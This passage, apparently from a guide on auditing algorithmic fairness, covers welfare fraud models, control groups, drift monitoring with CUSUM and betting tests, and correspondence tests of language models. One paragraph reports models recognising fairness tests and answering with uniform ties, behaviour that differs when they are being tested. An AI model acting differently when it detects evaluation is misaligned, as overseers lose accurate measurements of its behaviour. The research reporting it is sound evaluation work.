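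The fewer people the model wrongly flags, the more uncertain the measured difference between groups is. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more. The 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.92 to 1.61, so the true rates could be equal. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, still 22% more, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47 and just exclude equal rates.

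The population had time to change, too. The trial's applications came from the pandemic, and the pilot covered only a few months in 2023.

The data that Lighthouse Reports published are enough to test only one of these explanations, chance, because they consist of totals for each group at a single threshold. Testing the other three requires individual scores and files, which only the city holds. The earlier results are also slightly uncertain, because when the city repeated its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce the original split into training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same.

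### Keeping a comparison group

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare it with caseworkers handling the same applications. But according to Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. The register suggests both could be partly right, since officers reviewed the flagged applications and income staff handled the rest, but only after the model had sorted them. This review doesn't show whom caseworkers would have selected without the model.

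The city could therefore compare the pilot only with figures from an earlier period, and any change in applicants, rules or staff would affect that comparison. Keeping a random comparison group for the whole phase, as in a limited release, solves this problem because any change in applicants affects both groups.

Grimon and Mills did this with a child protection tool in Colorado, where teams of about five workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could look up a risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The screen showed no score for the others. The section on causes of bias covers the trial's results for Black children and for injuries. An owner introducing a system can also learn several things from the trial's design.

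In Grimon and Mills's trial, the average child had 2.2 reports. If each report had been randomised separately, families with many reports would have been more likely to have the tool used at least once, which would have left mostly families with few reports in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills therefore assigned each household once and kept it in the same group. A welfare office should do the same with repeat applicants.

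The random draw also needs checking. A coding error by the organisation running the tool made some children's assignment depend on how many siblings they had. The researchers adjusted for family size in the analysis and confirmed that the two groups were otherwise alike.

The trial measured the effect of having access to the score, whether or not a team used it. Workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Comparing cases by access is right for the owner, since ordinary staff will also ignore the tool some of the time. However, the same pool of workers handled both groups, so anything they learned from the scores may have changed how they treated the comparison families, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

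A second trial offers some evidence that such tools need not widen gaps. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. They found no evidence that access to the score increased racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

A comparison group measures a system's overall effect much more precisely than its effect on gaps between groups. Suppose Amsterdam had split its 1,600 applications evenly, with 400 women and 400 men in each half, and about 10% of every group was wrongly selected. The comparison would clearly show a doubling of the flag rate from 7% to 14%. But the estimated difference between the model's gap between women and men and the caseworkers' gap would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. An owner who wants to know whether the system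 is fairer than the staff needs several times as many cases, or a comparison group that runs for longer.

The comparison leaves applicants in a process with a known bias because nobody knows whether the new system is better. Some people will object to this, and their objection would be strong if the new system were known to be better.

### Checking cases the system did not flag

Amsterdam's income staff could still send an unflagged application to enforcement. This catches some errors, but only ones that look suspicious to staff. The owner needs a random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many the model missed.

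Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) takes such a sample routinely. Its model checks requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, the department mixes randomly chosen control cases with those the model flags as risky. The employee who handles a case doesn't see a risk rating and isn't told whether the model selected it. This removes one source of biased labels, because the model's selection can't influence the employee's judgement.

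The control cases give DWP a live baseline. In that year the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. If both began to find less fraud, the likely cause would be less fraud or laxer checking. If only the model did, that would suggest a problem with the model.

DWP makes less use of the control cases when testing for fairness. It compares how often the model flags each group and how often those flags prove right, and treats a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model flagged people without UK nationality more often than UK nationals, but staff refused the two groups' flagged requests equally often. The model flagged some age groups more often, but staff refused their flagged requests less often. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. Neither measure uses outcomes for unflagged requests, so DWP cannot use them to estimate how likely an honest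 applicant in each group is to be flagged. It could estimate this with enough control cases.

Random samples of unflagged cases have to be fairly large, because few of those cases contain errors. Suppose the welfare office flags 400 of 1,600 applications and finds 160 errors. It then checks a random 120 of the remaining 1,200 and finds 5 more, which implies 50 missed errors in total and a true positive rate of 160 out of 210, or 76%. But the true number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 114, which would put the rate between 58% and 91%. The office therefore cannot tell from one quarter's sample whether the system finds the required 75% of errors. It has to pool samples from several quarters, and it needs even more data to compare groups.

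If random checks are too expensive, the office can draw more of them from scores just below the threshold, where errors are more likely, as long as it takes some from every score range and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a similar idea in an outreach programme for former jail inmates in Johnson County. Each month, a model ranks about 27,000 people and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The outreach team doesn't know which tier a person comes from, so differences between tiers cannot come from staff trying harder with the high-risk group. A randomly chosen control group shows what happens without outreach.

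### Outcomes that arrive late

The first outcomes to arrive are rarely typical. In this invented example, the welfare office has flagged applications from 100 women and 100 men, and half the flags in each group are correct. The office usually clears sound applications quickly but takes longer to prove errors, particularly for women, because their files more often need papers from a former partner.

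| After two months | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared so far | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Errors confirmed so far | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Still open | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong flags among closed cases | 40 of 50 = 80% | 40 of 70 = 57% |
| Possible range once all cases close | 40% to 90% | 40% to 70% |

The 23-point gap comes entirely from the speed of the checks. An office that raised the threshold for women in response would create the inequality it was trying to remove. The ranges in the last row run between the results with all open cases counted as correct and with all counted as wrong, and they show that the result is still undecided.

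The office should therefore track applications by the month they arrived, and compare two groups only when nearly all of that month's checks have closed for both groups. Until then it can monitor measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the number of flags, each group's selection rate and the number of open cases. A rise in investigations like Amsterdam's would show up in the flag counts within weeks.

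Early hospital visits can also be a misleading measure of harm. An investigation may lead a family to have an old health problem treated, which looks like new harm in hospital records. Grimon and Mills had decided in advance to ignore hospital visits in the first 30 days. Their trial also shows how a short follow-up can hide an effect. On an index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, access to the score reduced harm by 0.050 standard deviations for all children, but by 0.062 for those reported in the first year, who had more time for visits to occur. They had not planned the second analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

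### Recording overrides

The owner's log should cover both dismissed flags and investigations of people the system did not flag. Each entry should include the score, the reviewer, the reason, the eventual outcome and whether the reviewer saw the score before reaching a view. Without that last item, the owner cannot tell independent judgement from agreement with the system.

The reasons staff give for disagreeing with a score need some interpretation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When workers disagreed with a score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on past records and particular risk factors. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, so a low override rate in the middle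 range may mean only that staff are not using the score there.

Overrides can also reveal a technical fault. The Talking Machines summarises research on a tool that displayed some wrong scores because of a glitch. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. If overrides rise suddenly, the owner should check the software before sending staff for more training.

### Conditions for leaving the phase

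Members of the Smart Check team wanted to continue the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, spoke of about 12 more months, because the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. At the pilot's pace, 12 months would have brought in about 6,400 applications. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, that sample would have had an 80% chance of detecting the gap, so the request made statistical sense. But no sample can prove that discrimination is absent, and the team also wanted to refine the model during that time, which would have meant restarting the count of applications after each change.

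An owner avoids this situation by deciding before release what the system has to show, and by when. DWP's public record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the department retrains its model after a significant fall in performance or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. These are sensible triggers, but without numbers two officials could disagree about whether either had occurred. For the welfare office, the conditions for moving to routine operation might be:

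| Condition | The office's limit |
|---|---|
| Stable settings | Same model, threshold and forms throughout the baseline period |
| Complete outcomes | At least 95% of checks closed in every group |
| False positive rates | Whole interval for the gap between women and men within 3 points; neither rate above 10% |
| Objectives | At most 25 flags per 100 applications, half of them right, three quarters of errors found |
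| Comparison group | Flags right at least as often as caseworkers' own selections |
| Overrides | No unexplained difference between women and men with equal scores |
| Small groups | A named list of groups with undecided results, each with extra random checks |

The condition on false positive rates largely determines how long the phase lasts. With 1,200 correct applications from each sex per quarter and false positive rates near 8%, the interval extends about 2.2 points either side of the measured gap, so the office could leave the phase after one quarter only if the measured gap were below 0.8 points. After three quarters, the interval narrows to about 1.3 points either side, and the office could leave with a measured gap of up to 1.7 points. In practice it will need somewhat longer, because it estimates the number of correct applications from a sample.

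When an office corrects a setting, it normally has to start its baseline measurements again, but raising the threshold is a partial exception. The office can recalculate its earlier results at the new threshold, as Amsterdam could have done, and then only has to confirm that staff behave the same way with fewer flags.

The office also needs conditions for stopping early. It could suspend the flags if they exceed 25 per 100 applications for two months in a row, which it can check without outcome data, or if the whole interval for the gap lies above 3 points. It also needs a deadline, perhaps 12 months after release. A system that has met neither set of conditions by then should go back to a shadow run.

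## Monitoring in long-term operation (maturity phase)

Suppose the welfare office's system has met every condition for leaving the stabilisation phase. The office now has a baseline for each group and a steady supply of outcome data. It must detect real changes in the gaps between groups without reacting to every chance fluctuation, and decide when to repeat the full set of tests.

### Drift in a live system

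A fairness gap can change even when the system does not. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found an example in Cook County, Illinois, where owners pay property tax in proportion to the assessor's estimate of their home's value. The assessor revalues each part of the county only once every three years. In 2017, the estimates for the southern suburbs favoured owners of expensive homes. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its assessed value was about 27% lower relative to its price. Prices then rose much faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones, and by the next revaluation the difference had shrunk to about 23%, although no assessed value had changed.

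The market also affected how well a new model seemed to work. A machine-learning model that the county introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of this distortion, but the same model had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem there. Prices stalled that year in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the model's new values for those neighbourhoods were too high. Someone who evaluated the model in only one of these places would have attributed the market's effects to the model. The system's owner should therefore measure the gap just before an update as well as after it and, if possible, keep some cases on the old version for comparison.

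### The veterans' surgery study

Measurements like Liu's are rare, so researchers also run models on old records to see how gaps would have developed. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models resembled an established American surgical risk calculator and did not use race. They then scored all later cases and measured the models' performance for each quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

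The study followed two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other was recalibrated whenever a detector found that calibration across the whole population had worsened. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match recent outcomes but does not relearn how risk depends on each patient's features. The detector triggered it twice for the model predicting death, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model.

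| Gap | Model left alone | Model recalibrated for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its original size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Calibration error by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so ended larger than in the model left alone |

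False positive rates followed the same pattern as accuracy. Some gaps barely changed. For example, the readmission model became less accurate overall, but its gaps by race stayed stable. Most gaps in calibration by race also stayed stable.

The pneumonia model was at first 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, so the small advantage probably became a growing disadvantage. Recalibration could not reverse this because it applied the same correction to all patients.

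In the last row of the table, recalibrating the pneumonia model left a larger gap between men and women, but neither group was worse off. Without recalibration, the model's predictions got worse for men and stayed about as good for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped men more, probably because they made up 91% of the cases and so had the most influence on the correction. An owner should therefore monitor each group's figures as well as the gap between them.

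Accuracy can also be misleading about the main harm. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, yet its true positive rate was 18 points lower for women. The recalibrations also caused this kind of harm by pushing the readmission model's true positive rate below its original level.

Nobody used these models to treat patients, so the study does not include staff reactions. The figures for women are also imprecise because women accounted for only 158,677 cases over 11 years. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of comparisons, though they used a 1% significance level to reduce false findings. The results are still a good reason to check every group before installing a recalibrated model, even if its overall performance has improved.

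### What to track, and how often

Outcomes arrive last, so the office also needs figures from the earlier steps of each case. It should calculate all of them by group.

| What to track | How often | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Weekly | More blank fields in one group's applications |
| Scores | Weekly | One group's scores move towards the threshold |
| Flags | Weekly | One group's selection rate rises |
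| Final decisions and overrides | Monthly | Caseworkers dismiss fewer flags on one group at equal scores |
| Outcomes, including the random sample | Quarterly | The gap in false positive rates grows |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Monthly | Several complaints describe the same fault |

The early figures can reveal serious problems. Davis and colleagues mention a case in which a count of alerts was enough to show that something had changed. A sepsis model produced 43% more alerts in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the hospital then temporarily switched it off.

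Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that users may also notice a failing tool before monitoring detects it. Complaint totals are harder to interpret, since some groups complain less readily than others. The office should read the complaints and compare how often each group's appeals succeed.

How often the office should test depends on the number of cases. If only a dozen applications a month come from a minority, a weekly false positive rate for that group is mostly noise. The office should also compare each period with the original baseline. If it compared each quarter only with the one before, a gap could grow by half a percentage point a quarter and reach six points in three years without any single change looking alarming.

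Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, borrow from hospital quality control the distinction between common-cause variation, which is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable system, and special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. Seasonal variation is common-cause. If more self-employed women apply every winter, the office can estimate the usual winter gap and monitor deviations from it.

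### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the office runs one every month on new cases, and the groups' true rates stay equal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year and 84% after three. Retesting all the accumulated data each month also raises the risk, though more slowly. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may ignore the next one.

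A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. One correction halves the level with every test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. By the tenth test the level is about 0.005%, so only a very large gap or a very large sample would trigger an alarm.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence over time. The owner chooses a limit for the gap, a slack that ignores very small excesses, and an alarm level for the sum. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a limit of 0.10 for the selection-rate difference, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. After each period, the monitor calculates:

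new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + gap − limit − slack)

The table applies these settings to six periods.

| Period | Gap | Gap − 0.10 − 0.01 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 (alarm) |

In the first period the calculation gives −0.02, but the sum stays at zero so that good periods don't delay a later alarm. Because of the slack, a gap that stays between 0.10 and 0.11 breaks the limit but never raises an alarm.

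The same source tested these settings by simulating a worsening in 21 combinations of model and data set. The monitor flagged nine of them within two steps of deployment because they exceeded the limit from the start. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the worsening and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven reached a gap of nearly 0.13, but the simulation ended before its sum passed 0.10.

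An owner can also measure the excess from the baseline gap instead of the limit. A monitor set to a limit of 0.10 does not flag a gap that grows from 0.02 to 0.08, while one set to the baseline does not flag a gap of 0.20 that was there from the beginning. An office with enough data can run both, using the limit to enforce its requirement and the baseline to find changes early.

### Fixed windows

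A fixed-window monitor evaluates each period separately. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, alerts users when a period's confidence interval falls entirely outside an allowed range. Suppose each gap in the table has a margin of error of ±0.05. Even the interval for the largest gap, from 0.09 to 0.19, includes values within the limit, so no single period would raise an alarm. CUSUM does raise one because the gap was too high for five periods in a row.

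Fixed windows are easier to explain and catch a sudden large fault as soon as the window closes, but they are worse at detecting small, lasting changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that collects 100 CT images a day. The daily share of unsuitable images was up to 1% in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. A fixed limit raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed just inside the limit, so staff could easily have mistaken the lasting change for a single bad day.

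### Tests that stay valid at every look

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check after every case. Imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets that a system treats women and men differently. Cases arrive in pairs, one woman and one man. The sceptic chooses a stake before seeing each pair, and the result multiplies the money by:

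1 + stake × (decision for the woman − decision for the man)

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's money grows by 20% if the system flags only the woman, shrinks by 20% if it flags only the man, and otherwise stays the same. If the two groups have equal flag rates, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop once the money reaches 20 units. After 30 pairs with only the woman flagged and 10 with only the man flagged, the sceptic has 1.2³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ = 25.5 units, enough to conclude that the rates differ. To compare false positive rates, the auditor uses only correct applications.

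If a requirement allows a small gap, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each bet. The auditor then needs two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and detects a violation when the money in either one has multiplied by 40. Detection is slow if the true gap is barely above the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a related test, also with a tolerance, for auditors who can only query a deployed model.

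Chugg and colleagues compared betting to repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected tests were occasionally faster, but only with false positive rates above 50%. Tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting stayed within its guaranteed false positive rate, while the corrected tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

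The betting test limits the chance of any false alarm over the system's whole life, whereas a CUSUM monitor will eventually produce one. CUSUM is simpler and starts afresh whenever its sum returns to zero, so it suits routine monitoring in which an alarm leads to an investigation. The betting test is better for a decision with serious consequences, such as suspending a system.

### False-alarm interval and detection delay

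The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. A higher alarm level lengthens both.

Suppose the welfare office applies CUSUM to the quarterly difference between women's and men's false positive rates, with its limit of 3 points and a slack of 0.5 points. Chance gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A standard approximation gives these results:

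| Alarm level | False-alarm interval if the true gap is 3 points | Delay if it rises to 4 points | Delay if it rises to 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 years | 4 quarters | 1 quarter |
| 4 points | 44 years | 8 quarters | 2 quarters |

The lower level is the better choice here because one unnecessary investigation in seven years does little harm compared with an extra year of needless checks on women. The office also has to add the time needed to complete the checks, which can take up to three months after each quarter.

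Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured both quantities on artificial patient records for 16 diseases, each in three versions. This gave 48 runs of 40 windows, with 1,200 patients per window. From the twentieth window, they made the model miss more and more cases among patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The monitor tracked how far the gap in equalised odds between these patients and commercially insured ones rose above its baseline. They set the alarm level as a multiple of the baseline's standard deviation.

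| Alarm level | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | False-alarm interval, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle level, the model scored an average of about 3,000 patients between the change and the monitor's alarm. This average understates the delay because it leaves out the eight changes that the monitor missed.

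At the middle level, all 27 false alarms occurred in one of the three versions of the data, and seven of the eight missed changes occurred in another. The version with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, so the monitor set a high alarm level where the change was hardest to see. A level that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another. Roy and colleagues advise choosing the false-alarm interval first, then setting the level using data from the site where the monitor will be used.

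The evidence for these monitors is weaker than the evidence that fairness drifts. Liu observed a live system, and the veterans' study used real records. But the KAISEN records and the CT stream were artificial, the drift in the CUSUM test on 21 combinations was simulated, and the betting experiments used public data sets. These tests show that the methods can detect a known change under controlled conditions. It is unknown how often an alarm in a working office would be justified.

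### When outcomes are missing

The office can keep monitoring inputs and scores while it waits for delayed outcomes. An alarm from this monitoring may reflect only a changed base rate, the case that Asiaee and Aryan analysed, so the office should respond by checking a random sample earlier than planned.

Outcomes can also be missing more often for one group. One of the models that Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center predicts readmission, but the hospital may not learn of readmissions to other hospitals. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups are readmitted, but 10% of the first group's readmissions and 30% of the second group's are to other hospitals. The hospital's records would then show readmission rates of 18% and 14%. A correct model would appear to overestimate the second group's risk, and recalibrating it separately for each group on these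 records would make it underestimate that risk. The owner should track the share of missing outcomes in each group and trace a random sample of them.

If the welfare office responds to a few good years by cutting its sample of unflagged applications from a tenth of them to a fortieth, the margin of error on its estimate of the errors among them roughly doubles. If it stopped checking them altogether, it could no longer measure either error rate.

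A report should also state the smallest gap the monitor could have detected. In the KAISEN data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest group had so few positive cases that a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

A full audit can take months, and the owner may want to update the model before it ends. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, studied which updates leave an audited result intact. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models that the owner might adopt next. The auditor estimates the current difference in selection rates, then identifies which of the possible new models would keep that difference within a set tolerance. The owner can switch to any of these. An earlier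 method required the new model to repeat the old model's answers on the audit's test cases, which left almost no room for useful updates.

The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how varied the candidates are. For a list of 100 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the researchers' formula gives roughly 70,000 cases, which is enough even in the worst case. In experiments that replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest, 1,000 cases gave estimates that were off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on school records. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no number of cases is enough if the candidates' complexity is unlimited.

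The method preserves existing gaps between groups, even unfair ones. It also covers only the population in the sample, and the proofs concern mainly selection rates, so an approved update could still raise women's false positive rate. The welfare office can check each update more simply by keeping a set of recent applications with known outcomes, scoring them with the old and new versions, and comparing every metric by group. It should also count the people in each group whose result changes, because two versions can have equal rates but flag different people. It should add new cases to the set regularly, or developers will tune new versions to it.

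### When to repeat the full tests

Monitoring covers a few figures, while a full re-test repeats the release tests, including paired tests and combined groups. The office should write down in advance what will trigger a full re-test.

| Trigger | Rule for the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Time | Once a year, even if no monitor has raised an alarm |
| Changed system | Before anyone installs a retrained or recalibrated model, a new threshold, a new form or a supplier's update |
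| New population | When the benefit opens to new applicants, or any group's share of applications moves 5 points from the baseline |
| New use | Before another department uses the scores, or staff use them for a different decision |
| Unexplained alarm | When an investigation does not find the cause within a month |

Most legal rules on audits require them at set intervals or when the system changes, and Liu argues that changes in the market should also trigger them. In Cook County, an owner could have predicted the direction of the drift from house prices alone. For the welfare office, the equivalent is a change in the mix of applicants, which it can detect without outcome data. An annual test is still worth keeping because it covers people and faults that nobody thought to monitor.

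An unchanged model can become far less useful when it is applied to a new population. In the first year of Vanderbilt's other model, which predicts suicidal behaviour, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, and the figure rose to 136. Among the original patients it was about 22. A re-test should therefore report results for the old and new populations separately, and break each down by sex and ethnic group. The Vanderbilt analysis did not include a breakdown by sex or ethnic group.

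The same figure can mean something different when a model is used for a new purpose. Vanderbilt used its readmission model to judge the quality of care, and in the last year of the study actual readmissions may have been falling relative to the predictions. As a measure of care, this could be good news, since fewer patients came back than expected. If the hospital began using the scores to choose patients for extra help, the same fall could mean that the predictions had become too high. If they were too high for only one group, patients in that group would take places from sicker patients in the other.

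## Testing systems that run on another company's language model

The re-tests described so far depend on the office knowing when its system changes. If the system runs on a language model that another company operates, the office may not know. Suppose the welfare office lets applicants explain a change of income in a letter. A language model reads each letter and recommends whether a caseworker should check the application. The office writes the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with every letter), but the supplier runs the model and decides when to alter or replace it.

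### What is different about a language model

The office's older model reads fixed fields, so the office can withhold the applicant's sex. A letter, however, mixes evidence with signs of identity, such as a name, a stay in a maternity ward or the grammar of someone writing in a second language.

The output can also be free text. A model that summarises letters for caseworkers may leave out relevant details more often for one group than for another. To test this, the office can have it summarise a female and a male version of 100 letters that all give a medical reason for a missed deadline. If the reason appears in 90 of the men's summaries and 78 of the women's, caseworkers will see a weaker case for women, even though the model makes no recommendations.

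A model's assessments also depend on the form of answer it is asked to give. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six formats. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did, and choices between two résumés depended on which came first. The researchers treat readiness for use as depending on the whole configured system, including its prompt and rules. An office that rewrites its prompt would therefore need to test the system again.

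General models also have uses that their suppliers cannot foresee. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can set a single fairness target for such a model, because fairness depends on context. They want suppliers to study how development choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they serve, and they want the organisations that deploy the models to evaluate them in use. They also warn that researchers know little about how development choices affect fairness in later uses. A supplier's assurance that it balanced its training data is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats the office's applicants.

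### The correspondence test

A correspondence test is a paired test, like the one run before release, in which the files differ only in a name or a similar signal of group membership. Economists developed it by sending invented job applications to employers. It suits language models because a tester can produce thousands of files and needs no access to the model's internals.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring. For 6,006 American job postings, they built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name, and asked the models whether to call each applicant. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured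 White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Testers should therefore look for gaps in both directions, whatever older studies found.

Several design choices can change the result, including how a résumé signals the candidate's group and the order in which résumés are presented. Names also suggest social class, so a test needs many of them. Models can still be biased when names are removed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés, and models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle social markers. It runs each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and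 averages the results so that a preference for one position is not mistaken for social bias.

The order in which applications are listed can affect a model's ranking as much as the applicants' demographic group does. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models rank four applications at a time. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect on the same rankings.

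Models can also recognise a fairness test when identical applications are shown side by side. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked all four applicants equal every time, so these comparisons revealed nothing about preferences. Applications that differed only in a hobby were also ranked equal every time, so the ties may simply reflect identical text. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness, and for single applications none did. A tester should therefore submit applications one at a time, or vary their quality so that each group has each quality level equally often.

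Testers can easily give the groups different applications by mistake. This happened in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, where a reworded prompt seemed to lower the scores of Black applicants, who averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale against 3.43 for White applicants. With the same applications for both groups, Black applicants averaged 3.23 and White applicants 3.17.

Before trusting a result of "no gap", the tester can add a known gap to the data and check whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish an added gap of 0.10 from zero.

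Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found little average discrimination in evaluations of freelancers' profiles, but signs of productivity carried different weights for different groups. The tester should therefore also report results by level of qualification.

### A worked example with repeated runs

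Language models can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the model recommends a check in 60% of runs for the female version of a letter and 40% for the male version. If the office runs each version once, there is a 48% chance that both get the same answer and a 16% chance that only the man gets a check, even though the model recommends checks more often for the woman.

The office therefore takes 200 letters, writes a female and a male version of each using 20 names per sex, and runs every version ten times, for a total of 4,000 calls (single requests to the model). For each letter, it counts the check recommendations for each version and subtracts the male count from the female count. The results here are simplified.

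| Extra checks for the female version, in ten runs | Letters |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 0 | 140 |
| −2 | 15 |

The average is (15 × 4 + 30 × 2 − 15 × 2) / 200 = 0.45 extra checks in ten runs, or 4.5 percentage points. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.38 checks. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of about 0.1 checks, or 1 point, so the 95% interval is about 2.6 to 6.4 points. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the office cannot yet say that it exceeds a 3-point limit.

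As a control, the office runs the male versions another ten times and compares the two sets of results. The inputs are identical, so if the results differ by several points, the model or its settings probably changed during the test.

For a fixed number of calls, testing more letters with fewer runs each usually gives a more precise average, as long as each letter gets at least two runs to show how much the answers vary. Using a variety of names matters too, because with only one female and one male name, no number of calls could separate the model's response to sex from its response to those two names.

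The variation is also a problem in itself, because a real applicant gets only one answer. The office can reduce it by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Gao and colleagues treat answers at that setting as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that identical requests can still produce different answers.

### Facchini's study of venture funding

Even a well-designed test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one correspondence test over 13 months to see how well its results held. Models from five suppliers had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how many euros. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The names suggested two sexes and six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua)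 or less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

This gave 216 founder profiles, and Facchini submitted each one 25 times, making 5,400 calls for each model and pitch. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then tested six models in October 2026 on the original pitch and five new pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

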